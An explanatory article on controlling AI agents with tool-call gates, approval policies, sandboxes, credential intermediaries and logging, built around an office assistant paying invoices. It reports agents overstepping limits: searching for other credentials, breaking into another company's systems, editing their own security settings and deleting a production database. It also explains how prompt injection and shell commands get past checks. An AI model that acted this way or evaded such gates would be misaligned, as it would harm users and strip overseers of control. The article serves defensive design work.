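# Controlling what AI agents do by checking their tool calls, requiring approval and keeping records

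## How AI agents act through tools, and what a gate does

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It requests an action, receives the result and decides what to request next, until it has finished the user's task. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software functions that search a database, run a command or send a message. Because tools have effects outside the conversation, developers place software controls between the model and its tools. These controls can check each requested action, hold some for approval and record what happened.

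An AI office assistant at a small company might have four tools, which let it read the user's mail, read files on the company's drive, send email and transfer money from the company's account.

### The loop and the tool call

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. A task goes round the loop like this:

1. The harness sends the model a block of text containing the user's request, any standing instructions and a description of each tool, with its name and the arguments it takes.
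2. The model answers with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with given arguments.
3. The harness reads the call, runs the function and collects the output.
4. The harness sends the model the earlier messages again, together with the model's own reply and the new output.
5. The model makes another call or finishes, and the harness keeps going until the calls stop.

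The developer guides of two large providers, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, describe nearly the same five steps. Suppose the user has asked the office assistant to pay this week's invoices, and the assistant has found one from a paper supplier. Its request would look roughly like this, in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents:

```
{
  "id": "call_0417",
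  "name": "transfer_money",
  "input": {
    "recipient": "Northfield Paper",
    "account": "EXAMPLE-2291",
    "amount": 1840,
    "currency": "GBP"
  }
}
```

The name identifies the function, the input contains the arguments, and the id lets the harness match the eventual result to the request. The call is only text at this point, and no money moves until another program acts on it. According to Anthropic's guide, "The model never runs anything on its own." Because the harness has to pick up the call before anything happens, a developer can add a check there that reads the exact arguments and then allows, changes or refuses the call.

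Anthropic runs the web search, web fetching and code execution tools on its own servers, and the customer's program usually receives details of a call only after it has run. A check in the customer's harness comes too late for these calls, so the customer's main way to control these tools is to decide whether to switch them on.

A call can be well-formed without being permitted. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls fit the format the developer defined, but a payment to the wrong person can fit that format too. It is more useful here to follow OpenAI's reliability advice, which is to avoid making the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the harness looks up the supplier's account number in the company's own records, the model can't supply a wrong one.

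### Four reasons for a dangerous action

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about its coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overreach, which Anthropic calls "overeager behavior". The agent understands the user's goal and tries to achieve it, but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and, without asking anyone, began searching configuration files for other credentials. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like sensible problem-solving.

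An agent can also misjudge what its action will affect. When a user at Anthropic said "cancel my job", the agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest-matching name, which could have been a colleague's.

The third reason is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file, web page, email or other material that the agent will read, and those instructions redirect it from the user's task to the attacker's. An assistant that reads mail and makes payments is an obvious target. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email-security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The attackers sent fake invoices for about $88,000, mainly to financial controllers, in emails containing text that people couldn't see but an email-reading agent could read. The same month, *Attackers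 Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

The last case is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Such an office assistant might copy files to an outside account for a purpose that nobody gave it. Anthropic wrote in spring 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release. Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from overreach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on evaluation tasks with some safeguards switched off, broke into another company's systems without any outside attacker directing them.

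Anthropic notes that the defense in all four cases is to block the action. A gate can stop a bad payment even if nobody knows why the agent proposed it, but the cause affects which evidence is useful. Prompt injection leaves a trace because the instruction came from an outside source, whereas overreach may leave none. Every document the agent read can be genuine, and the only problem is that nobody authorized the step. A gate that checks only for signs of attack will miss this, so somebody has to specify for the gate what the user allowed.

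### One payment, checked and recorded

Three mechanisms help control what an AI agent does. Mediation means routing its tool calls through a checkpoint outside the model. The gate is the decision at that checkpoint to allow an action, refuse it or hold it for approval. This decision follows a set of written rules called the policy. Provenance logging means recording what the agent did, along with the sources and permissions behind it.

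The £1,840 payment in the earlier example is for Northfield Paper, a real supplier that has billed the company for years, but this week's email gives a new account number. Without controls, the harness would run the transfer as soon as the call arrived.

With mediation, the harness passes the call to the checkpoint, the only component with the credentials for the company's bank. The gate applies the policy, which allows payments under £2,000 to accounts on the company's list of suppliers. All other payments need the finance manager's approval. This payment is under the limit, but the account is not on the list, so the gate holds it. The manager sees the recipient, the sum and the account number. She also sees that the account number came from an email received that morning. She calls the supplier on the phone number in her own files, learns that its account has not changed, and rejects the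 payment.

The harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of its call, and the assistant moves on to the other invoices. Anthropic's coding agent similarly returns a denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block.

The log now has an entry containing the call with its exact arguments, the user's original request, the email that supplied the account number, the rule that stopped the payment, and the manager's name and decision. The company could use this entry to find any earlier payment that the same email had influenced.

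If any one of these is missing, the others lose much of their value. A gate on the transfer tool achieves little if the assistant can reach the bank by another route. Without provenance, the manager would have seen a familiar supplier and a plausible sum, and might well have approved the transfer. With only a log, the company could have found out where its money went, but not until after the transfer.

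*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a permission as a rule that allows one specific operation or access. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that lets a sensitive operation proceed or widens the grant. Having a tool doesn't give the agent any of these, because the tool list shows only what the agent is able to call. Permission for one step also doesn't carry over to the next. The office assistant may be allowed to open the payroll file to answer a question but not to email it to anyone.

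### Where these ideas come from

The idea of this checkpoint is more than fifty years old. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A legitimate user might write hostile programs, so keeping outsiders away was not enough. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

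Anderson compared Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, with this standard. Most of it ran in a state that suspended the hardware's memory checks, so the checks did not always apply. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the standard either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

An agent closely resembles Anderson's troublesome user because it has legitimate access and composes its own requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adopts nearly all of the old design. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and places enforcement in a monitor outside the model, so security doesn't depend on the model behaving well. For the office assistant, Anderson's requirements mean that the assistant cannot edit the payment policy, that no tool reaches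 the bank except through the checkpoint, and that the checkpoint's code is short enough for someone to read. Reviewer models, which are second language models that judge proposed actions, don't easily meet the last requirement.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) proposed a set of design principles. The best known is least privilege: every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. An assistant that is only summarizing mail does not need the payment tool, so the harness should not offer it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes a real case involving Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it exempted one routine network command. A security researcher showed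 that instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent leak secrets through the exempt command. The exemption went beyond least privilege because the agent did not need to run that command with arbitrary arguments.

Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply to gates. Complete mediation requires a check on every access. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier answer, because the authority may have changed since. If a company removed a supplier from its list yesterday, the gate should not allow a payment just because the account passed last week. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and listing what is allowed. An error in that list makes the gate refuse something legitimate, and a user complains, whereas an error in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

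Records may not be able to replace prevention. A record of tampering can help an owner discover misuse, but a clever attacker may be able to erase it. An agent that can write to its own log may likewise be able to erase evidence of what it did.

### Why agents are harder to govern than ordinary programs

An auditor can read a payroll program's code beforehand to see which accounts it will touch, but an AI agent plans its steps as it works. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant preparing a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company, and the user may never have considered whether to allow that.

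Least privilege is difficult to apply to agents because nobody knows at the outset exactly which privileges the job needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a phone app's developer can declare its permissions when the user installs it, whereas an agent gets its task in plain language and the task can change along the way. An agent with too few permissions gets stuck, and one with too many can take actions that the user never had in mind.

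The other difficulty is that instructions and data reach the model in the same text. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Parameterized queries fixed this by ensuring that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, language models don't separate instructions from data internally. They only predict the next token, a small unit of text, so prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

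Developers can mark outside text as data and train models to ignore instructions in it. That helps, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have kept getting past such markings, and conjectures that they always will. Banning the agent from following anything in outside material would make it useless, because it has to follow links and learn from documentation. Zhou and Zhang draw a more workable distinction, in which information may influence a decision without granting authority. For example, the office assistant can learn from an invoice how much the supplier is asking for, but nothing written in the invoice can give it permission to pay. A gate outside the model can enforce this even when the model has been fooled.

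The text that the model works from is also limited in size. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to at one time, as a "working memory". On the company's current models it holds up to a million tokens, and every tool result takes up some of that space. When a session outgrows the window, compaction replaces the older turns with a summary, which the model itself writes in the version described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. A limit that the user set early in the session may be lost in the summary.

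## Deciding which actions need a gate

To pay a week's invoices, the office assistant might make fifty tool calls, most of which only open emails and files. If the gate held all fifty for approval, the user would be quicker doing the job alone. The designer has to choose which calls to hold, based mainly on what would happen if a call were wrong.

### From tools to consequences

The procedure has four steps:

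1. List every tool the agent can call, including any that the harness supplies by default.
2. Write down every effect each tool could have, including effects nobody intends.
3. Rank the effects by whether anyone can undo them, whether they reach outside the organization, how much they could cost, and whether they change the agent's own permissions or monitoring.
4. Decide which calls to allow, which to hold for approval and which to refuse.

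When listing effects, the designer shouldn't rely on the description that comes with a tool. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that under the protocol's specification, these marks should not be trusted unless they come from a trusted source. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that can extend themselves, ranks each tool by its least reversible effect. If a developer declares a tool's actions easier to undo than its effects allow, the system won't start.

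Reversibility comes in degrees. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that can only be compensated for, and actions with no practical remedy. Sending a mistaken email belongs to the third group, because the sender can follow it with a correction but can't take it back. *AURA-Eval* (2026) distinguishes restoring data from reversing real-world consequences. An administrator may be able to delete a misdirected message from a colleague's inbox, but the colleague may already have read it.

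*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) classifies actions by reach, distinguishing effects on the user's own objects from effects on another party, an external address or something shared. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 0-to-10 scale of harm the company used to grade sessions with its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

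Changes to permissions and monitoring need separate attention because they may do no harm at the time. Turning off a log, for example, causes problems only later, when nobody can check what the agent has done since.

These answers are hard to combine into one score. An email to a colleague is as irreversible as one to a journalist, and the two differ only in how far they could spread and how much harm they could do.

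### Why the unit is the call

Some products decide whether to ask for approval based on which tool the agent is using. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this in ChatGPT Actions and in LangChain, a software library for building agents. This approach is simple, but it treats an email that leaks payroll data the same as a lunch invitation, because the agent would send both with the same tool.

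*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) classifies each call together with its arguments. Searching a calendar is read-only, rescheduling a meeting and notifying everyone is visible to others, and deleting a recurring event is destructive. Arguments also matter when an agent uploads ("pushes") code. Pushing code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one is a leak. Anthropic therefore has its gate check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs.

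Even a tool call's full arguments may not be enough to decide whether it needs a gate. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another the project's configuration makes the same command delete the source code and its history.

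A sequence of tool calls can be harmful even when each call looks acceptable on its own. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then tries to email to the auditor. The email tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a gate that ranks each call separately would allow the email. The gate can catch the problem only if it tracks where the report's contents came from. Some sequences are simpler to catch. A £2,000 limit on each payment does little against ten payments of £1,900 unless the gate also limits the daily total.

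### How Claude Code sorts its actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers a worked classification. In its auto mode, a reviewer model takes over most approvals from the user, and Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

- **Always allowed.** These are tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, plus specific actions that the user has approved in advance.
- **Allowed inside the project.** The agent can create and edit files in the project folder, where version control, which stores earlier versions of the files, lets the user review the changes.
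- **Sent for review.** Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system and can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends any blanket permission a user has given for shell commands, because that permission would put the most dangerous calls in the first tier.

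The reviewer model starts with more than twenty default block rules in four groups. The first covers destroying data or sending it outside, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. The second covers weakening security, for example by disabling logs or editing the agent's own permissions. The third covers things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code copied from an outside source or a service the user never mentioned. The last covers skipping review or affecting other people, for example by changing a shared resource the agent didn't create.

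The second group also spans the tiers. Edits inside the project folder normally go through without review, but auto mode sends any change to a protected file or folder for review. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists these protected locations, which include the agent's own settings, even when they sit inside the project folder. The default rules also take ownership into account. The agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but it may not delete someone else's stored data unless the user named it.

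Anthropic has kept revising this classification. In March 2026 the default rules blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, the shared version that other work builds on. The current rules allow them, subject to checks on the content. Anthropic has also added rules that block printing a live password into the transcript and disabling tests that guard security.

### Classifying the office assistant's calls

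The same questions, together with the company's existing payment rules, give the following treatment for eight of the office assistant's calls.

| Call | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read this week's invoices in the user's mail | Allow | It changes nothing, and the task requires it. |
| Read the payroll file | Hold unless the user asked for it | Once the assistant has the salaries, a later email could disclose them. |
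| Email a colleague to confirm a meeting time | Allow | Nobody can recall it, but it stays inside the company and a mistake costs little. |
| Email invoice totals to the outside auditor | Hold | It leaves the company, and nobody can recall it. |
| Email the payroll file to a personal address | Refuse | The leak would be serious and permanent. |
| Email the IT desk to request a higher payment limit | Refuse | It could widen the assistant's own permissions. |
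| Pay £1,840 to an account on the supplier list | Allow | The company may not get the money back, but the list restricts who can receive it and the limit caps the loss. |
| Pay £1,840 to a new account | Hold | The money could go to a stranger, with no reliable way to recover it. |

Four of these calls use the email tool, and between them they get all three treatments.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate software through the screen, is stricter about payments. It tells developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before confirming any financial transaction. The same applies to deleting data, changing who can access something, sending messages on the user's behalf and taking medical-care actions. Explicit permission in the user's original request is enough for some lesser steps, such as uploading or renaming files. The user has to do a few actions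 personally, including the final step of changing a password.

Under OpenAI's guidance, a person would also confirm the payment to the listed supplier. The company making the payment relies instead on its earlier decision to list the supplier. That seems reasonable for small, regular bills, as long as the assistant can't edit the list.

Payments also rank near the top in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes twelve classes of action for financial institutions. It rates contacting a customer as hard to reverse, moving funds as irreversible, and filing a report with a regulator as irreversible with legal effect. On this measure alone, an unsupervised agent that can only read data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The classes are a research proposal, so a bank would still have to check what sign-off its regulator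 requires.

### Making the action undoable instead

Sometimes the designer can remove the need for approval by changing the action. The assistant could save a draft instead of sending an email, or move a file to a trash folder instead of deleting it. The harness could wait ten minutes before sending an email, or collect the day's payments into a batch that the finance manager releases at five o'clock.

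The same idea works for whole sessions of file changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can undo the changes. In 11 tasks where a routine command secretly damaged files, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it took the damage for normal behavior, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 ordinary tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with nearly the same success rate.

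Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs a command in a sandbox and then shows a reviewer model what the command did. A sandbox is an environment that confines a program to permitted files and network addresses. Caper saves the sandbox's state before running the command and restores it if the reviewer model rejects the command. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks.

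Caper can't undo anything that has left the sandbox, so it switches off outbound network access while the command runs. This kind of undo doesn't work for emails or payments, which have to leave the sandbox to be useful. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* notes that rewinding a conversation in chat software removes the text but doesn't reverse file changes or requests the agent has already sent. Reading a secret can't be undone either, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file. Delayed sending and payment batches help only if somebody checks before the deadline, and a settled payment can be recovered only if the bank or the recipient cooperates.

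The undo mechanism can also fail. An assistant that can empty the trash folder can destroy the backup along with the original. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes how restarting an agent from a saved point can repeat an irreversible action, such as a payment. That survey found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

Damage done by agents is often hard to undo. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was permanent and only 31% was easy to repair. People are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps, so these shares probably overstate how bad a typical mistake is.

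### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available count. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic used its model Claude to assess each call in context, including whether the action was reversible and what safeguards were present, and to rate its risk from 1 to 10.

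Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Most of the activity was low-risk. Some groups of similar calls had higher average risk, including retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) and deploying fixes to live web applications (3.6).

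These figures are a limited guide for a designer. They cover one provider, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests. Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the human-involvement figure is an upper bound. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version. Half of the office assistant's tools send something out of the user's control, so its share of actions that can't be undone is likely to be higher.

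A small share of calls can also affect a large share of tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly at 0.8% of calls, a task with fifty calls would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the chance will be far lower for some agents and higher for others.

Even so, the count suggests that most calls don't need a gate. Cursor, which makes a coding editor with a built-in agent, also finds that its reviewer model has to examine only a small share of actions, because lists of permitted commands and sandboxing handle many of the others.

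### Gating too much and too little

Requiring approval for too many calls can leave a system less safe than requiring it for a few. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many have stopped reading them. Others turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

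Gating too few actions does more direct harm. Automatic approval, which gives users no chance to refuse a request, was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

A rough calculation helps with the cases in between. Suppose that calling a supplier to confirm a new account number takes £5 worth of the finance manager's time and reliably exposes a fraud. For an £1,840 payment, the call is worth making if more than about one in 370 such payments would otherwise go to a thief. Invoice fraud is so common that few companies could be confident their rate is lower. Spending the same £5 to confirm a meeting time would almost always be a waste.

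The calculation works less well for rare, very large losses, because nobody has a good estimate of how likely they are. A company that could not survive losing its customer database should hold any call that might put the database at risk, however rarely the agent gets such calls wrong.

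## Placing the checkpoint so that every action passes through it

The office assistant's company has decided to hold every payment to a new account. That rule protects its money only if every attempt to pay passes through the checkpoint, including attempts that don't use the payment tool. Developers can put a checkpoint in five places between the model and the bank.

| Place | What it can inspect | What it misses | Who could switch it off |
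|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, because it only advises the model | Any call the model makes anyway | Anyone whose text the model reads and follows |
| Hook in the harness | Each tool call, its arguments and the conversation so far | What a program does after it starts, and requests that bypass the harness | The person running the harness, or the agent if it can edit the settings |
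| Proxy in front of tool servers | Each call to those servers, and each reply | Shell commands, direct requests and side effects inside a server | The proxy's administrator, or anyone who can connect the agent to a server directly |
| Operating-system sandbox with a network proxy | Every file and network address that a program inside it tries to reach | Misuse of permitted files and addresses | The user, by running a command outside the sandbox |
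| Service that performs the action | Every request, whichever program sent it | The user's task and the source of the data | The service's operator and the account's administrators |

Most systems need checks in more than one place. A hook in the harness can take the user's request into account, but it covers only the calls that pass through the harness. A check at the bank would cover every payment order, but the bank can't tell that the account number came from this morning's email.

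### Telling the model not to, or hiding the tool

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the prompt telling the model which tools not to use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with hiding the forbidden tools from the model. Uppala assembled descriptions of 507 tools for services such as payments, messaging and code hosting, then wrote 200 requests that called for a tool outside the agent's role. In one request, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override its access controls and issue a $5,000 refund. Three models each handled every request three times: with all the tools and no guidance, with all the tools and a list of the permitted ones, and with only the permitted tools.

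With no guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool for 48.5% to 68.5% of the requests. The list cut this to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Hiding the tools necessarily cut it to zero for all three, because the models had no forbidden tool to choose. The proxy that hides the tools also checks each call when it arrives, because a model could otherwise call a hidden tool it had read about in an email.

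The figures for prompting are probably too high for current agents. All three models are small, Uppala tried only one wording, and the main test forced the models to call some tool, so they could not decline. In a separate test, the models could decline requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call 99% of the time, whether or not it could see the forbidden tools. A better model lowers the failure rate, but an operator still can't know in advance which request will lead to a forbidden call.

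Hiding a tool works only when the agent doesn't need it. The office assistant can't pay invoices without the payment tool, so a checkpoint has to verify the recipient and the amount on each call.

### Hooks in the harness

A hook is code that the harness runs before each tool call. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that intercepts the model's reply, sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway, and pauses the agent until the gateway allows, blocks or holds the call. The gateway searches the arguments for 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as database commands hidden in a text field.

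In its developers' tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks, wrongly blocked 6 of 500 ordinary calls (1.2%) and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The attacks used documented techniques, so the perfect score is only weak evidence that AEGIS would block new ones. The delay is tiny compared with the seconds a model takes to reply.

AEGIS can't stop requests that a program sends outside the instrumented harness. Hooks also depend on settings that someone has to protect. Zhong and colleagues found reports of coding agents changing their editor's security settings, which they could do because a fixed rule let them write to any file in the project.

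### The Model Context Protocol and gateways

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A developer wraps a service, such as an accounting system, in a program called an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools with their descriptions and arguments. An MCP client inside the harness fetches the list and shows it to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the call to the server, which carries it out.

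MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between client and server. Under the current version (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026), the server refuses a client that connects without permission and directs it to an authorization server. The client opens a browser window, the user approves access, and the authorization server issues a token, which the client attaches to every later request. Each token works for only one MCP server, which must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass on the tokens it receives. A token also carries scopes, broad permissions such as reading files. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope, and the client can ask for a token with wider scopes.

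These rules leave several gaps. They are optional, and they don't apply to servers that communicate with the client directly on the user's own computer. Those servers take their credentials from the environment, a set of values that the operating system passes to a program. When a client asks for a wider token, it also requests the old scopes again, so an agent can end a long session with more authority than any single step needed. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) notes that the rules are designed for a person approving access in a browser, whereas more and more agents run in the cloud with no user present. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes repeated changes to the rules, and older servers may not follow the latest version.

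Even a well-chosen scope doesn't determine whether an individual call should be allowed. Permission to make payments covers both an £18 payment to a listed supplier and an £18,000 payment to a stranger, unless the server adds finer checks. Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in step that decides whether this agent may use this tool, with these arguments, at this time.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which the company released as a public preview in spring 2026, adds that step. It is a control plane, meaning a layer that decides which calls may run and leaves the running to the tool servers. It would handle the office assistant's payment as follows:

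1. When the client fetches the tool list, the toolkit scans the descriptions for hidden instructions and for names that imitate other tools, before the model reads them.
2. The assistant requests a payment of £1,840 to a new account. The toolkit identifies the agent and compares the call, including its arguments, with rules that the company has written in a policy language.
3. The toolkit allows the call, denies it or requires approval. The payments server receives the call only if the toolkit lets it through.
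4. The toolkit inspects the server's reply for planted instructions before the model reads it.

The rules run as ordinary software, so the same call gets the same answer every time, and Microsoft measured the delay at under a millisecond for typical rules. To show why prompts aren't enough, Microsoft ran 60 test prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent with only written safety instructions and measured a violation rate of 26.67%. The result shows that the instructions were weak, but it doesn't measure how well the toolkit works.

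As of April 2026, the toolkit judged each call separately, so it could miss calls that were each permitted but harmful in combination. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with Claude Haiku 4.5, which copied a configuration file containing a secret key into a new project and then published the whole project.

A gateway can't look inside a tool server either. Adam and colleagues describe a tool that, according to its description, only writes a file, but whose code also reports the size of each file to a metrics service. They propose analyzing the tool's code to find every effect, then having its developer put a small sandbox around each one. The client sends limits for each call, such as a folder that the tool may write to. Their approach depends on the developer's cooperation and on proof that the server is running the analyzed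 code.

### Why a shell tool defeats checks on text

Coding agents usually have a shell tool, which runs any command the agent writes. The harness can read the command, but the same command can have very different effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a routine build runs a script from a malicious outside package, and the script reads the user's login key and changes the shell's settings.

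The reverse problem is that many commands can have the same effect. If the usual delete command is blocked, an agent can still delete files with any other program that is able to, either directly or through a short script. A tool that runs code has the same weakness.

Harness makers have put a lot of work into filters for shell commands. Of the six major coding harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, Claude Code had about 150 default rules and VS Code Copilot had 122, implemented in 5,600 lines of code. Adding rules can catch more known commands, but the rules still check only the text of a command.

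Zhong and colleagues' study of 290 public reports shows how often the checkpoint's placement matters when agents damage files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Most (205) came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

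The main causes on the model's and the harness's side were these, with some reports counted under several:

| Cause | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | 130 | The model pursued the wrong goal, widened the task or misused a tool |
| Unfollowed instructions | 56 | The model ignored a rule, or the rule had dropped out of its context window |
| Prompt injection | 21 | The model followed an attacker's instructions |
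| Shell loophole | 77 | Rules for the harness's own file tools didn't cover shell commands |
| Filter blind to effects | 52 | A command's text gave no reliable sign of what it would do |
| Sandbox misfit | 41 | The sandbox blocked real work, or allowed harm within its limits |
| Rigid policy | 130 | Fixed permissions were too loose or too tight for the task |

Failures in the harness contributed to 218 reports and failures of the model to 168. Among the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. In 68% of the reports that showed the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

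These are shares of published complaints, so they don't measure how often agents damage files. But in many cases the harness had a rule against the action and the agent reached the same result through the shell, so a better model would not be enough.

A sandbox doesn't have to interpret commands, because the operating system checks each attempt a program makes to open a file, however that program started. Similarly, a network proxy that all outbound traffic has to pass through can limit connections to approved addresses.

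A sandbox's boundary is hard to draw. Zhong and colleagues found that some sandboxes blocked test suites and program builds, and the harness then offered to rerun the command without protection. Repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Only two of the six harnesses, Codex and Cursor, had a sandbox on by default, and both could fall back to running outside it. Even a working sandbox protects nothing inside its boundary. If the agent is allowed to contact a hosting company, a proxy that checks only addresses will allow a request to delete a server as well as a request for a status report.

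### Keys the agent never holds

A bank's payment system accepts any request that carries a valid key. If the agent holds the key, it can send requests from a shell or a script and skip the gateway. If only the gateway holds the key, those requests fail at the bank, even if nobody thought to block them.

Under this arrangement, the agent sends its call without a key. An intermediary checks the call, adds the key and forwards the request, so the key never appears in the agent's files or the model's context window. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that work this way. MiniScope forwards requests within the limits of one session and never shows the agent a reusable credential. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standard description of the operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the matching operation. If an intermediary added the key to any call the agent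 sent, the key would stay secret, but the agent could still make payments the user hadn't approved.

Each key should permit only the actions its task requires, and it should expire soon. A key for paying suppliers should not also allow adding new ones, and an agent that finds a one-hour key in an old file a month later can't use it. Most keys work for anyone who holds them, so a stolen key can be used until it expires. MCP's maintainers plan to promote a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which makes the caller prove that it also has a separate, matching secret key.

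An intermediary that holds many keys becomes a target. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway, a cloud hosting company, and decrypted some of its customers' stored variables, which hosting customers often use for passwords and keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at about 100,000 at most, or 1.85% of the total. Storing keys centrally keeps them away from agents, but the store needs strong protection, and its owner needs a way to replace every key quickly.

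### How PocketOS lost its database

Railway also hosted the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted that database. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

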